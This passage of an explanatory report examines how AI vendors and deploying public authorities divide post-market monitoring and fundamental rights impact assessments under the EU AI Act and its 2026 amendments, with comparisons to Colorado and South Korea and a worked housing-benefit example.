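# How AI providers and deployers share the monitoring of risks to users and fundamental rights

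## Providers, deployers and the risks that appear only in use

Public authorities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score loan requests and assess claims for public benefits. Often one organisation, such as a software company, develops, tests and sells the system, and another applies it to real people. Some of the harm appears only when the system is in use, so both organisations need to keep monitoring it after release. Each holds different evidence, and much of the difficulty is in combining it.

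The main European Union (EU) law on this subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits, and systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act defines the provider as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its professional work.

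Suppose a vendor sells a housing-benefit assessment tool to 40 municipalities. The tool reads an application and its supporting documents, compares them with the rules on income and rent, and recommends granting the benefit, refusing it or asking for more evidence. A caseworker then decides. Each municipality makes 200 decisions a month, for a total of 8,000. The vendor is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. The caseworker is the end user, the person who operates the system. The applicant is an affected person, meaning anyone for whom the output has consequences. So are the applicant's children, who may never learn that the tool exists.

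### How risks emerge after release

Tests before release cover only the cases that the testers had or thought of. An emergent risk is one that nobody foresaw, or could have seen, before release and that appears in real use. The US standards agency NIST argues for monitoring on the grounds that the behaviour of AI systems varies in unpredictable ways. Its staff held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the gaps and open questions they found. EU legislators gave a related reason in Recital 155, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the AI Act. They wrote that monitoring helps providers deal in time with risks from systems that continue to "learn" after release.

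A system's risks can change after purchase even if the software stays the same, because the people it assesses can change. Suppose the vendor developed the housing tool on applications from people with one employer and a steady wage. A warehouse then opens in one of the towns, hundreds of workers on hourly contracts apply, and the tool treats their uneven payslips as incomplete evidence.

Updates to the model can also create risks. The vendor retrains the tool to read scanned documents better, but a rise in average accuracy hides the fact that the new version misreads the tenancy contracts one region uses. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system's evolution in principle has no legal consequence. But the provider of a high-risk system should anticipate it when managing risks, and a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, the check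 against the Act's requirements before release.

Other risks come from how people use the tool. A municipality short of staff might start using the tool's scores to pick existing recipients for fraud checks, a purpose for which the vendor never tested it. Even when the tool is used as planned, caseworkers may check its recommendations less carefully over time. In the first month they read every file, but half a year later, with a backlog and after a long run of sensible recommendations, they confirm most at a glance. Suppose the tool errs in 5 cases of 100, and caseworkers catch 4 of those errors at first but only 1 later. Wrong decisions then rise from 1 to 4 in 100, or from 2 to 8 a month in a municipality that makes 200 decisions a month, although the tool's own error rate has not changed.

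Small errors can also accumulate against one group. The tool triggers requests for extra proof slightly more often when a name is spelled differently in two documents, which happens mostly to people whose names come from another alphabet. Each request delays an application by a week, and none looks unreasonable on its own. Over a year, people in this group wait longer and fall behind on rent more often, and some give up. If the vendor then retrains the tool on files that record those who gave up as unsuccessful applicants, the next version may treat similar applicants even worse.

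In several of these examples, the problem starts with the municipality rather than the software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also describes in its recitals biases that result from deployers' actions. A provider that examined only its own model would miss these biases.

### What each party can see

The vendor knows how it built the tool and can compare 40 customers, but it does not know whether a refused family was entitled to help. A municipality can eventually find that out, but only for its own applicants, and it knows little about what changed in the tool last month.

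| | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (a municipality) |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training data, test results, versions, known faults | The recommendations, and what the vendor's documents explain |
| Number of cases | Up to 8,000 a month, if the municipalities send data back | 200 a month |
| The applicants | The fields that the tool processes | The whole file, local conditions, conversations with the applicant |
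| How staff use the tool | Little, beyond clicks and times | Training, workload, habits, unofficial uses |
| What happened afterwards | Nothing, unless a municipality reports it | Final decisions, appeals, complaints, rent arrears |

The Act's rule on post-market monitoring, the provider's organised collection and analysis of data after release, reflects this split. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 72*, providers must gather and analyse data on performance throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but this wording does not by itself guarantee that the municipalities will send any.

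Neither the provider nor a deployer would find the following harm alone. Suppose that 10 of the 200 people who apply in each municipality every month hold several hourly paid jobs. After an update, the tool starts to count a single month of overtime as regular income, and the share of these applicants for whom it wrongly recommends refusal rises from one in ten to two in ten. The caseworkers follow the tool, so each municipality goes from one such wrongful refusal a month to two. Suppose also that only a quarter of the people wrongly refused file an appeal, and that every appeal succeeds.

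A municipality that used to lose one of these appeals every four months now loses one every two months, a change no welfare office would notice. The vendor sees 40 more refusals among 8,000 recommendations, a rise of half a percentage point that a change in rents or in the season could explain, and it never sees the appeals. The change is clearer when the appeals from all 40 municipalities are combined. Successful appeals by people with several jobs rise from 10 a month to 20, and the rise follows the update by however long an appeal takes. Explaining it requires both the municipalities' knowledge of why the refusals were wrong and the vendor's knowledge of what it changed and when.

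### Fundamental rights, and why a breach is hard to notice

In EU law, fundamental rights are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which binds the EU's institutions and binds member states when they apply EU law. A housing-benefit decision can affect the rights to non-discrimination, privacy, the protection of personal data, social and housing assistance, and an effective remedy before a court.

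A malfunction is a departure from what the system should do. If the tool crashes or reads a rent of 900 euros as 90, someone can see the fault by comparing the result with the specification. But a tool may breach people's rights without malfunctioning. For example, the vendor's specification might require the tool to request extra proof from anyone with more than three addresses in two years, because frequent moves often go with outdated records. The tool applies the rule consistently and passes every software test. But refugees who have recently left reception centres move often, so they get more requests, wait longer and more often lose their claim over a missing document. Under EU equality law, this is indirect discrimination if the apparently neutral rule puts people of, say, one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Whether the justification is adequate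 depends on the rule's purpose and whether a less harmful rule would achieve it, which can't be determined from records of the tool's operation.

The people affected also find it hard to spot this discrimination, because it shows up only when groups are compared and each person sees only the letter about their own case. The letter may not explain the decision either. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. One of its two examples is an application for a public benefit.

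The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* (2025), FRA based this finding on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews show that the problem exists in several countries and fields, but not how common it is. The Act's main way to identify such risks early is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before they use a system.

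Checking for discrimination also requires data that a welfare office may be reluctant to use, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The Digital Omnibus's new Article 4a gives deployers, as well as providers, a legal basis for processing such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) dates the article's application from the Omnibus's entry into force in July 2026. An organisation may use the data only if no other data would suffice, must delete them once it has corrected the bias, and may not give any other party access to them. A municipality could therefore compare refusal rates by ethnic origin, but under this provision it could not share the underlying records with the vendor. The article permits deployers to make such checks but does not require them to.

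### The legal calendar as of December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin, for the listed uses, on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum recorded that by summer 2026 only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act.

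The table combines the main entries in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with two later deadlines from the Omnibus.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, banned practices, duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; transparency rules; start of enforcement |
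| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for listed high-risk uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Provider and deployer duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Whether the delay covers monitoring and incident reporting is less clear than the table suggests. Article 113 sets the application dates, and its amended wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The deployer's duties are in Section 3, but Articles 72 (post-market monitoring) and 73 (reporting serious incidents) are in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the Omnibus did not delay those two articles, and they have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm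 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III.

Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the Commission explained to national delegations, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they have no practical effect because nobody is subject to them. The Commission used Article 86, on the right to an explanation, as its example and did not mention Articles 72 and 73, but the same reasoning applies to both.

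Published readings conflict, however, on when the duties start. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, instead lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to makers of AI in certain regulated products, and treats the Omnibus as having brought the duties forward. That reading has a basis in the text, because the original Article 113 delayed all the duties tied to such products until August 2027 and the new wording does not. The Commission's reading still looks stronger, because Article 72 has the provider check a system's continuing compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which do not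 apply yet.

For the housing tool, a transitional rule may matter more than any of this. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the Chapter III duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council specified in the recitals that a system counts as on the market from the first sale of its type and model. If the vendor first sold the tool in 2026 and does not significantly change the design, a municipality that buys it in 2029 can wait until August 2030 to comply. A significant redesign in 2028 would end the delay at once, which gives the vendor some reason to put off major changes, including useful ones.

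When they use the tool, the municipalities must already comply with EU data protection law, which the Omnibus leaves in force for the personal data involved, as well as equality law and national rules on administrative decisions. If a municipality wrongly refuses an applicant in December 2026, the applicant can appeal under those national rules, regardless of when the AI Act's obligations start to apply.

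## Settling who is provider and who is deployer, and dividing the duties

Before the vendor and the municipalities can divide the monitoring of the housing tool, they need to know which of them is the provider, because most of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider. The roles depend much more on what each organisation does with the system than on the labels in the contract. An organisation that bought a system as a deployer can therefore become its provider later, sometimes without noticing.

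### Fixing the roles

The procedure comes from the Act's list of definitions and from Article 25. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the definitions. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 25 in its current wording.

1. Write down the system's intended purpose. This is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation, and it largely decides whether the system is high-risk.
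2. Identify the provider, checking under whose name the system went on the market or into use. A city that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.
3. Identify the deployers, here the 40 municipalities.
4. Check whether anyone else has put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or given a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, whoever does any of these becomes the provider.
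5. Record the answer with the version number and the date, and repeat the check whenever the name, the model or the use changes.

Public authorities have a further reason to check the EU database, because Article 26 forbids them to use a high-risk system that is not registered there. The database entry should name the provider.

If one of the 40 municipalities replaces the vendor's name on the tool with its own, it becomes the provider, even though it has not changed the software. Article 25 allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the vendor can agree to keep doing the provider's work. The wording leaves unclear whether such a contract also protects the municipality against the regulator or only decides who does the work. The municipality can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the vendor's name on the product.

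Retraining is harder to judge. Suppose the municipality retrains the tool on two years of its own decisions to fit local rents. This is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. If the vendor planned for local retraining, tested its effects and set limits, the municipality remains a deployer as long as it stays within those limits. If the municipality decides on its own to have a consultant retrain the model, and the new version handles some applicants' documents worse, the municipality has probably become the provider. Adjusting a setting as described in the instructions should not make it the provider.

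On a literal reading, a municipality that starts using the scores to pick existing recipients for fraud checks remains a deployer, but one that is breaching its duty to follow the instructions for use. Article 25's rule on new purposes does not apply, because the housing tool is already high-risk. That rule covers only systems that were not high-risk before, such as a general-purpose assistant that a town begins to use for ranking housing applications. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system, which includes changes that alter its intended purpose. But the definition requires a change to the system, and this municipality has not changed the software. The distinction matters because a provider would have to put the tool through a conformity assessment for fraud selection, while a deployer in breach has to stop using it that way.

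Official guidance may settle such cases. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

A municipality that becomes a provider takes on all the obligations listed in Article 16, including a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, registration and corrective action. The vendor is no longer the provider of that municipality's version but must cooperate with the municipality. Where relevant, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A vendor is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. The exemption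 suits makers of general tools, but hardly suits a vendor whose tool was high-risk from the start.

The change of role also makes monitoring harder, because the new provider has only its own 200 decisions a month to learn from. If ten municipalities each retrain the tool, there are eleven providers. The vendor still has 6,000 decisions a month from the other 30 municipalities, but each of the ten sees only its own decisions and could easily miss an error like the miscounted overtime.

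### Which duties fall on whom

The Act already sets out much of the division of duties for high-risk systems. The last column of the table shows which party needs the other's work to do its own part properly.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer | Who depends on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life (Art. 9) | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on rights before first use (Art. 27) | Both |
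| Instructions | Writes them (Art. 13) | Follows them (Art. 26(1)) | Deployer |
| Logging | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls (Arts. 12, 19) | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months (Art. 26(6)) | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Gathers and analyses data on performance (Art. 72) | Monitors operation on the basis of the instructions (Art. 26(5)) | Both |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it (Art. 14) | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Art. 26(2)) | Deployer |
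| Input data | Specifies what data the system needs (Art. 13) | Ensures that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative (Art. 26(4)) | Deployer |
| Informing | Warns deployers and authorities of risks; reports serious incidents (Arts. 20, 73) | Tells applicants that it uses the system (Art. 26(11)); tells the provider and the authority of risks and incidents (Art. 26(5)) | Provider, for harm it cannot see |
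| Correcting | Repairs, disables, withdraws or recalls the system (Art. 20) | Suspends use if it has reason to suspect a risk (Art. 26(5)) | Both |

The division of duties is weakest in the row on monitoring. Because the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", the provider largely sets the scope of the deployer's duty. If the vendor's instructions cover only crashes and slow responses, a municipality could follow them fully and never count successful appeals. It would still have to act if it had reason to suspect a risk to applicants' rights, but it might never find such a reason. A municipality should therefore read the monitoring chapter of the instructions before it buys the system, while it can still ask for changes.

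Deployers' duty to inform providers is also loosely defined, because it applies "where relevant" and Article 26 does not define relevance. Under a special rule, banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

### How practitioners judge the division

Some of the organisations subject to these rules had already noticed the mutual dependence. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. They chose participants with different positions, including civil society groups and small and large companies in banking, health care, manufacturing, law and other fields. Some of the companies were providers and some were deployers. Two researchers coded the transcripts without a prior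 theory, grouping statements into themes and the themes into broader dimensions. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. Interviews on this scale can show which problems practitioners perceive but not how common those problems are. The study also describes no public authority among its participants, so the view of a municipality is missing.

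Many company representatives thought the Act left responsibility along the chain unresolved. Jungheinrich, a forklift manufacturer, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the provider cannot give the deployer all the necessary information because it does not know what the deployer will use the system for. An AI provider said customers were frightened to learn that Article 26 would require them to make sure themselves that their data suited the purpose. A representative of an industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected almost all of them to become AI systems, and foresaw "an insane administrative effort". This fear may be somewhat exaggerated, since Article 26 covers only high-risk systems and most office software will not be high-risk.

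A civil society representative wanted the fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27 to be "strong and meaningful", with published results, and complained that the Commission was planning a questionnaire too minimal to be useful. Hacker and his co-authors find it hard to justify requiring banks and insurers to assess their effects on every fundamental right, because the Charter binds private companies directly only in part. This objection does not apply to a municipality, which is a public body.

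They based their discussion of Article 72 on legal analysis, not on the interviews. They welcomed a template for the provider's monitoring plan but thought it would come too late, because the Commission's deadline for it was six months before the duty was due to start. The Omnibus has since moved both dates, shortening the gap to three months for listed high-risk uses.

Hacker and colleagues propose deleting the deployer's monitoring duty wherever it adds nothing to tort law, the law under which injured people claim compensation. Tort law already requires anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions, which they argue include monitoring it. It also applies to AI systems in every risk category, and courts know how to use it. They would keep the deployer's duty to warn providers and authorities of incidents.

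This exchange would work badly for the housing tool. Tort law depends on someone suing, and a family that does not know the tool exists will not sue. The authors concede that tort law has no public enforcement apparatus. Their version would also require municipalities by statute to report incidents but not to look for them. The companies' complaint about cost still deserves an answer, and clarifying who monitors what is probably a better one.

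### Four principles for dividing the monitoring

Under the Act both parties monitor, but Articles 26 and 72 do not settle who should track what. One option is to assign each check to the party that controls the cause of the problem. The vendor decides what goes into an update, so it would check each update for new errors. The municipality decides how many files a caseworker handles in a day, so it would check whether caseworkers still read them. The party that finds a problem could then fix it, but this approach fails when the party in control cannot see the result, as with the vendor in the overtime example.

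Giving the task to whoever sees the harm corrects for that. The Act's duties for deployers similarly assume that the deployer knows more about the system in operation and controls its use, though Hacker and colleagues doubt that this is always true of AI. Municipalities receive the appeals and meet the applicants, but each has too few appeals to recognise a pattern like the overtime error.

Another test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose it takes 30 hours to build a report that sorts successful appeals by type of applicant. If all 40 municipalities build their own, they spend 1,200 hours. If the vendor builds one and each municipality spends 2 hours connecting its appeals register, the total is 110 hours. By this test, the vendor should do the work that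 is the same everywhere, leaving each municipality the work that depends on local knowledge. But even if the vendor could easily find its own faults, it may prefer not to in the months before 40 contracts come up for renewal.

Finally, the municipality chose to use the tool, while the applicants had no say. This is a good reason for the municipality to stay answerable to them whatever the vendor does. It is a weaker reason to give the municipality technical work, because a small welfare office that chooses a tool may still lack a statistician to do that work. The municipality may also have had little choice, for instance if a ministry prescribed the tool.

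These principles conflict when the tool requests extra proof because two documents spell a name differently. The vendor controls the matching rule that causes the requests, which favours making the vendor responsible for monitoring them. But the municipality chose to use the tool, and the delays and rent arrears appear only in municipal files, which favours making the municipality responsible. Suppose that 20 of each municipality's 200 monthly applicants have names from another alphabet. One municipality would need a long time to tell a real difference from chance, whereas the vendor could compare 800 such applicants every month. The vendor could therefore monitor the problem more efficiently, which again favours making it responsible. But if the comparison uses records of ethnic origin under the new Article 4a, the municipality may not pass those records on, which makes the more efficient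 arrangement unlawful.

The vendor and the municipalities can divide the task. The vendor can test the system with pairs of invented applications that differ only in the spelling of a name, which requires no data about real people. It can also write one method for comparing waiting times, which each municipality then applies to its own files. The municipality decides what it owes to people who waited too long. More generally, whoever sees a harm should count it, and whoever controls the cause should explain and repair it. The parties can decide who builds the shared tools based on cost, but the organisation that chose the system should answer to the people affected. The Act does not prescribe this split, so the parties have to write it into their contract.

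### Long supply chains and overlapping duties

A system can involve more than these two parties. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that many systems come from a chain of companies that supply one another with components and services, and that the outcome depends on how all of them work together. Each company can see only a short way along the chain, a limit they called the accountability horizon. The housing tool might combine one company's language model with another's document scanner and a third's cloud service. When the tool misreads a payslip, each company can blame another, and the municipality may not know that some of them exist. Rules that attach duties to fixed roles may therefore assign them to organisations that cannot perform them and leave out those that can.

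In the Bertelsmann interviews, for example, BMW asked who takes over the obligations for a general-purpose model once a customer has adapted it beyond a certain threshold, since only the original maker can fulfil some of them, such as disclosing how well the model resists cyberattacks.

One reply is that duties can overlap on purpose. If several parties must each do what they can, nobody needs to identify a single responsible one. In Hacker and colleagues' account, tort law requires each party in the chain to do what is possible and reasonable given its degree of control. Article 25 of the AI Act also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs, with an exception for most free and open-source components.

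Having both parties monitor the same risks improves detection only if each keeps checking carefully. Suppose the vendor misses 30% of faults and the municipality, working independently from different evidence, also misses 30%. Together they miss 9%. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and each misses 60%, together they miss 36%, which is more than the 30% that one careful party would miss alone. The contract should therefore give the two parties different evidence to examine and require each to tell the other what it checked.

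Article 25's rule on role changes fits poorly with this reply. When a municipality becomes the provider, the vendor must still cooperate but no longer has the provider's duties for that version. The Act therefore replaces one responsible party with another, often a less capable one.

### How Colorado and South Korea divide the duties

Colorado's legislators have chosen duties that overlap much less. Their first AI law, which the governor signed in May 2024, never took effect. They postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), then replaced it in May 2026 after Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court.

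Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, the categories of data behind it and its known limitations. Developers must also supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. The housing vendor would have had to give notice of the update that changed how its tool counts overtime if it knew, or should have known, that the update was likely to affect the results materially.

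Deployers must keep records for three years and give notice that they use the system. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the system's role, and on request they must offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. The law contains no general duty for deployers to monitor the system or to tell the developer what went wrong. The earlier law required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the replacement also drops the duty to report algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly require developers to inform deployers, and deployers to inform the people affected.

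The Colorado law relies more on liability. In a discrimination case, courts decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer, and a contract cannot make one pay for the other's discriminatory acts. Both therefore have a financial reason to monitor, even without a duty to do so. But a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, which may encourage developers to describe a tool's purpose narrowly. The law also exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, so it might not cover the reuse of housing scores to select people for fraud checks.

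Colorado also differs on when a deployer becomes a developer. A modification counts as substantial there only if it materially changes the system's use, so a deployer that retrained the tool for the same purpose would probably not become its developer, though it might well become the provider under the AI Act.

The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave on 20 November. Enforcement may start later. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that the pause in the xAI case also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.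 The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a promise does not bind future enforcement (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, divides the roles differently. It places its duties on "AI business operators", which either develop AI or use a developer's AI to offer products and services. Operators of high-impact AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems, must manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documentation. They need only make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights in advance. The law defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and has a separate term for people whose lives, safety or rights the AI significantly affects.

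An office that applies a finished tool in its own work fits the definition of a user better than that of an operator. On that reading, a Korean town using the same housing tool would see the appeals and the rent arrears, as its European counterpart does, but the AI Basic Act would not require it to monitor the tool or to tell the vendor about them.

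## Assessing the effects on fundamental rights before use

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk system. The FRIA covers how their use of the system may affect people's rights. Its main value for monitoring is that it identifies the harms a deployer, such as a municipality, should look for once the system is running. Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments, and South Korea only asks operators to make an effort to conduct them.

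### Who must assess, and what the assessment contains

Article 27, whose amended wording appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires two groups of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess any system that is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Other deployers, such as banks and insurers, must carry out an assessment if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

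The housing tool falls under the first rule because it helps public authorities decide who is entitled to a benefit. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not need an FRIA, but a ministry using the same software does. A hospital does not need one for a system that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

Whether deployers must make a FRIA also depends on how the provider classifies the system. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the vendor could pass off its tool as a document sorter, none of the 40 municipalities would have to make a FRIA. According to eucrim's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warned that broad readings of this exemption could let systems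 used in law enforcement avoid the stricter rules.

A FRIA has six required parts. The right-hand column shows what a municipality might write for the housing tool.

| Required content | Entry for the housing tool |
|---|---|
| The deployer's process in which it will use the system | Caseworkers see the recommendation after registering an application and before deciding |
| Period and frequency of use | Four years from January 2028, about 200 decisions a month |
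| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their partners and children; especially hourly workers, people with several jobs and refugees who have recently moved |
| Specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | More requests for extra proof when documents spell a name differently, and therefore longer waits |
| How the deployer carries out human oversight, following the instructions for use | Trained caseworkers with time to read the file and authority to depart from the recommendation |
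| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The head of the welfare office can suspend the tool; a second caseworker handles complaints |

The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, so the 40 municipalities could share the parts about the software. Each would still have to describe its own process and applicants. If a municipality signs the vendor's assessment unchanged, it relies on a company that has an interest in selling it the tool.

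If the deployer considers that one of the six parts has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. Article 27 sets no interval for checking, so a municipality that never checks may never find that anything has changed. It can avoid this by deciding in advance to update the information when there is a new version of the tool, a new group of applicants (such as the warehouse workers), a cut in staff, or a proposal to use the scores for something else.

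After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the filled-in template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the AI Act. It does not have to wait for approval. The deployer may be exempt from notifying the authority if the authority has allowed the system into use for exceptional reasons such as public security. It is unclear from Article 27 whether an update requires a new notification. Deployers that are public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

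The duty starts on 2 December 2027, but the transitional rule for older systems can postpone it to August 2030. It is unclear what "first use" means for a municipality that has used the tool since 2026. If only a future first use counted, the systems that have run longest would never need a FRIA, and the 2030 deadline for public authorities would lose much of its purpose. It would be safer for such a municipality to plan to complete a FRIA by August 2030.

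### The draft template and the overlap with data protection

On 16 November 2026 the AI Office published a draft of the template and a draft explanatory notice. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). They therefore cover the six parts in the table, from the deployer's process to its response if something goes wrong. FRA contributed to the draft template.

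The notice covers which deployers must make a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), when they must make it, and how this duty relates to the provider's obligations. The deployer's assessment overlaps with the provider's. As part of its risk management, the vendor must analyse foreseeable risks to fundamental rights from the tool's intended use in general. A municipality assesses the tool's use in one office, with its own staff and applicants, and must take into account the information that the vendor supplies under Article 13, on instructions for use.

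The European Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer for a trial in which they apply the template to one of their own systems. Once the template is adopted, the Commission expects deployers to use it for every fundamental rights impact assessment and plans to offer it as an automated tool on its AI Act information platform.

Many municipalities will already have carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The original Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to "complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already met one of the article's obligations. The European Parliament and Council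 replaced this with a more practical rule, which lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. The template must allow for both.

This still applies only where the DPIA already meets the obligation concerned. A DPIA for the housing tool would probably describe the data, the software and the organisations involved, and the municipality can refer to those descriptions. It would be less likely to compare how often different groups have to send extra proof. A DPIA might correctly conclude that the municipality needs applicants' past addresses and stores them securely, but that doesn't help determine whether a rule about people with more than three addresses puts refugees at a disadvantage.

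In principle, a DPIA should also consider rights other than data protection. In guidance prepared for the Commission, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues that this seldom happens in practice, because organisations justify their decisions using the categories of data protection law and give other rights limited attention (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

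The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, Catalonia's network of data protection officers, shows one way to combine the two documents. The deployer describes the processing, the AI system and the organisations involved once, at the beginning, then decides whether the project needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The data protection analysis has its own part, so the deployer is less likely to treat a finding about data security as a finding about discrimination.

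### How well organisations recognise risks to rights

The best evidence on this comes from FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study behind the 38 interviews mentioned earlier. The agency combined desk research with interviews and focus groups, and did the fieldwork in 2024. According to van der Have's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the study covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Housing benefit is a public benefit.

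According to eucrim's summary, self-assessments by providers and deployers were often insufficient because they lacked knowledge and might do only the minimum. The summary also describes measures against the risks as fragmented and often heavily reliant on human oversight, which may fail if staff trust the output too much or do not notice errors.

The housing tool shows why that reliance is a problem, because its caseworkers caught far fewer errors after half a year. If the only safeguard in a FRIA is "a caseworker checks every recommendation", the FRIA could be accurate when the municipality signs it and badly wrong six months later.

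Some of FRA's findings may reflect unfamiliarity with a new law, because the interviews coincided with the Act's adoption. The interviewees also had no official template. FRA completed the study before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the findings do not cover the amended rules. They suggest that many organisations will need much more help with the fourth part of the FRIA, the specific risks, than with describing their own process.

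### Criticisms of the FRIA, and the case for a simple form

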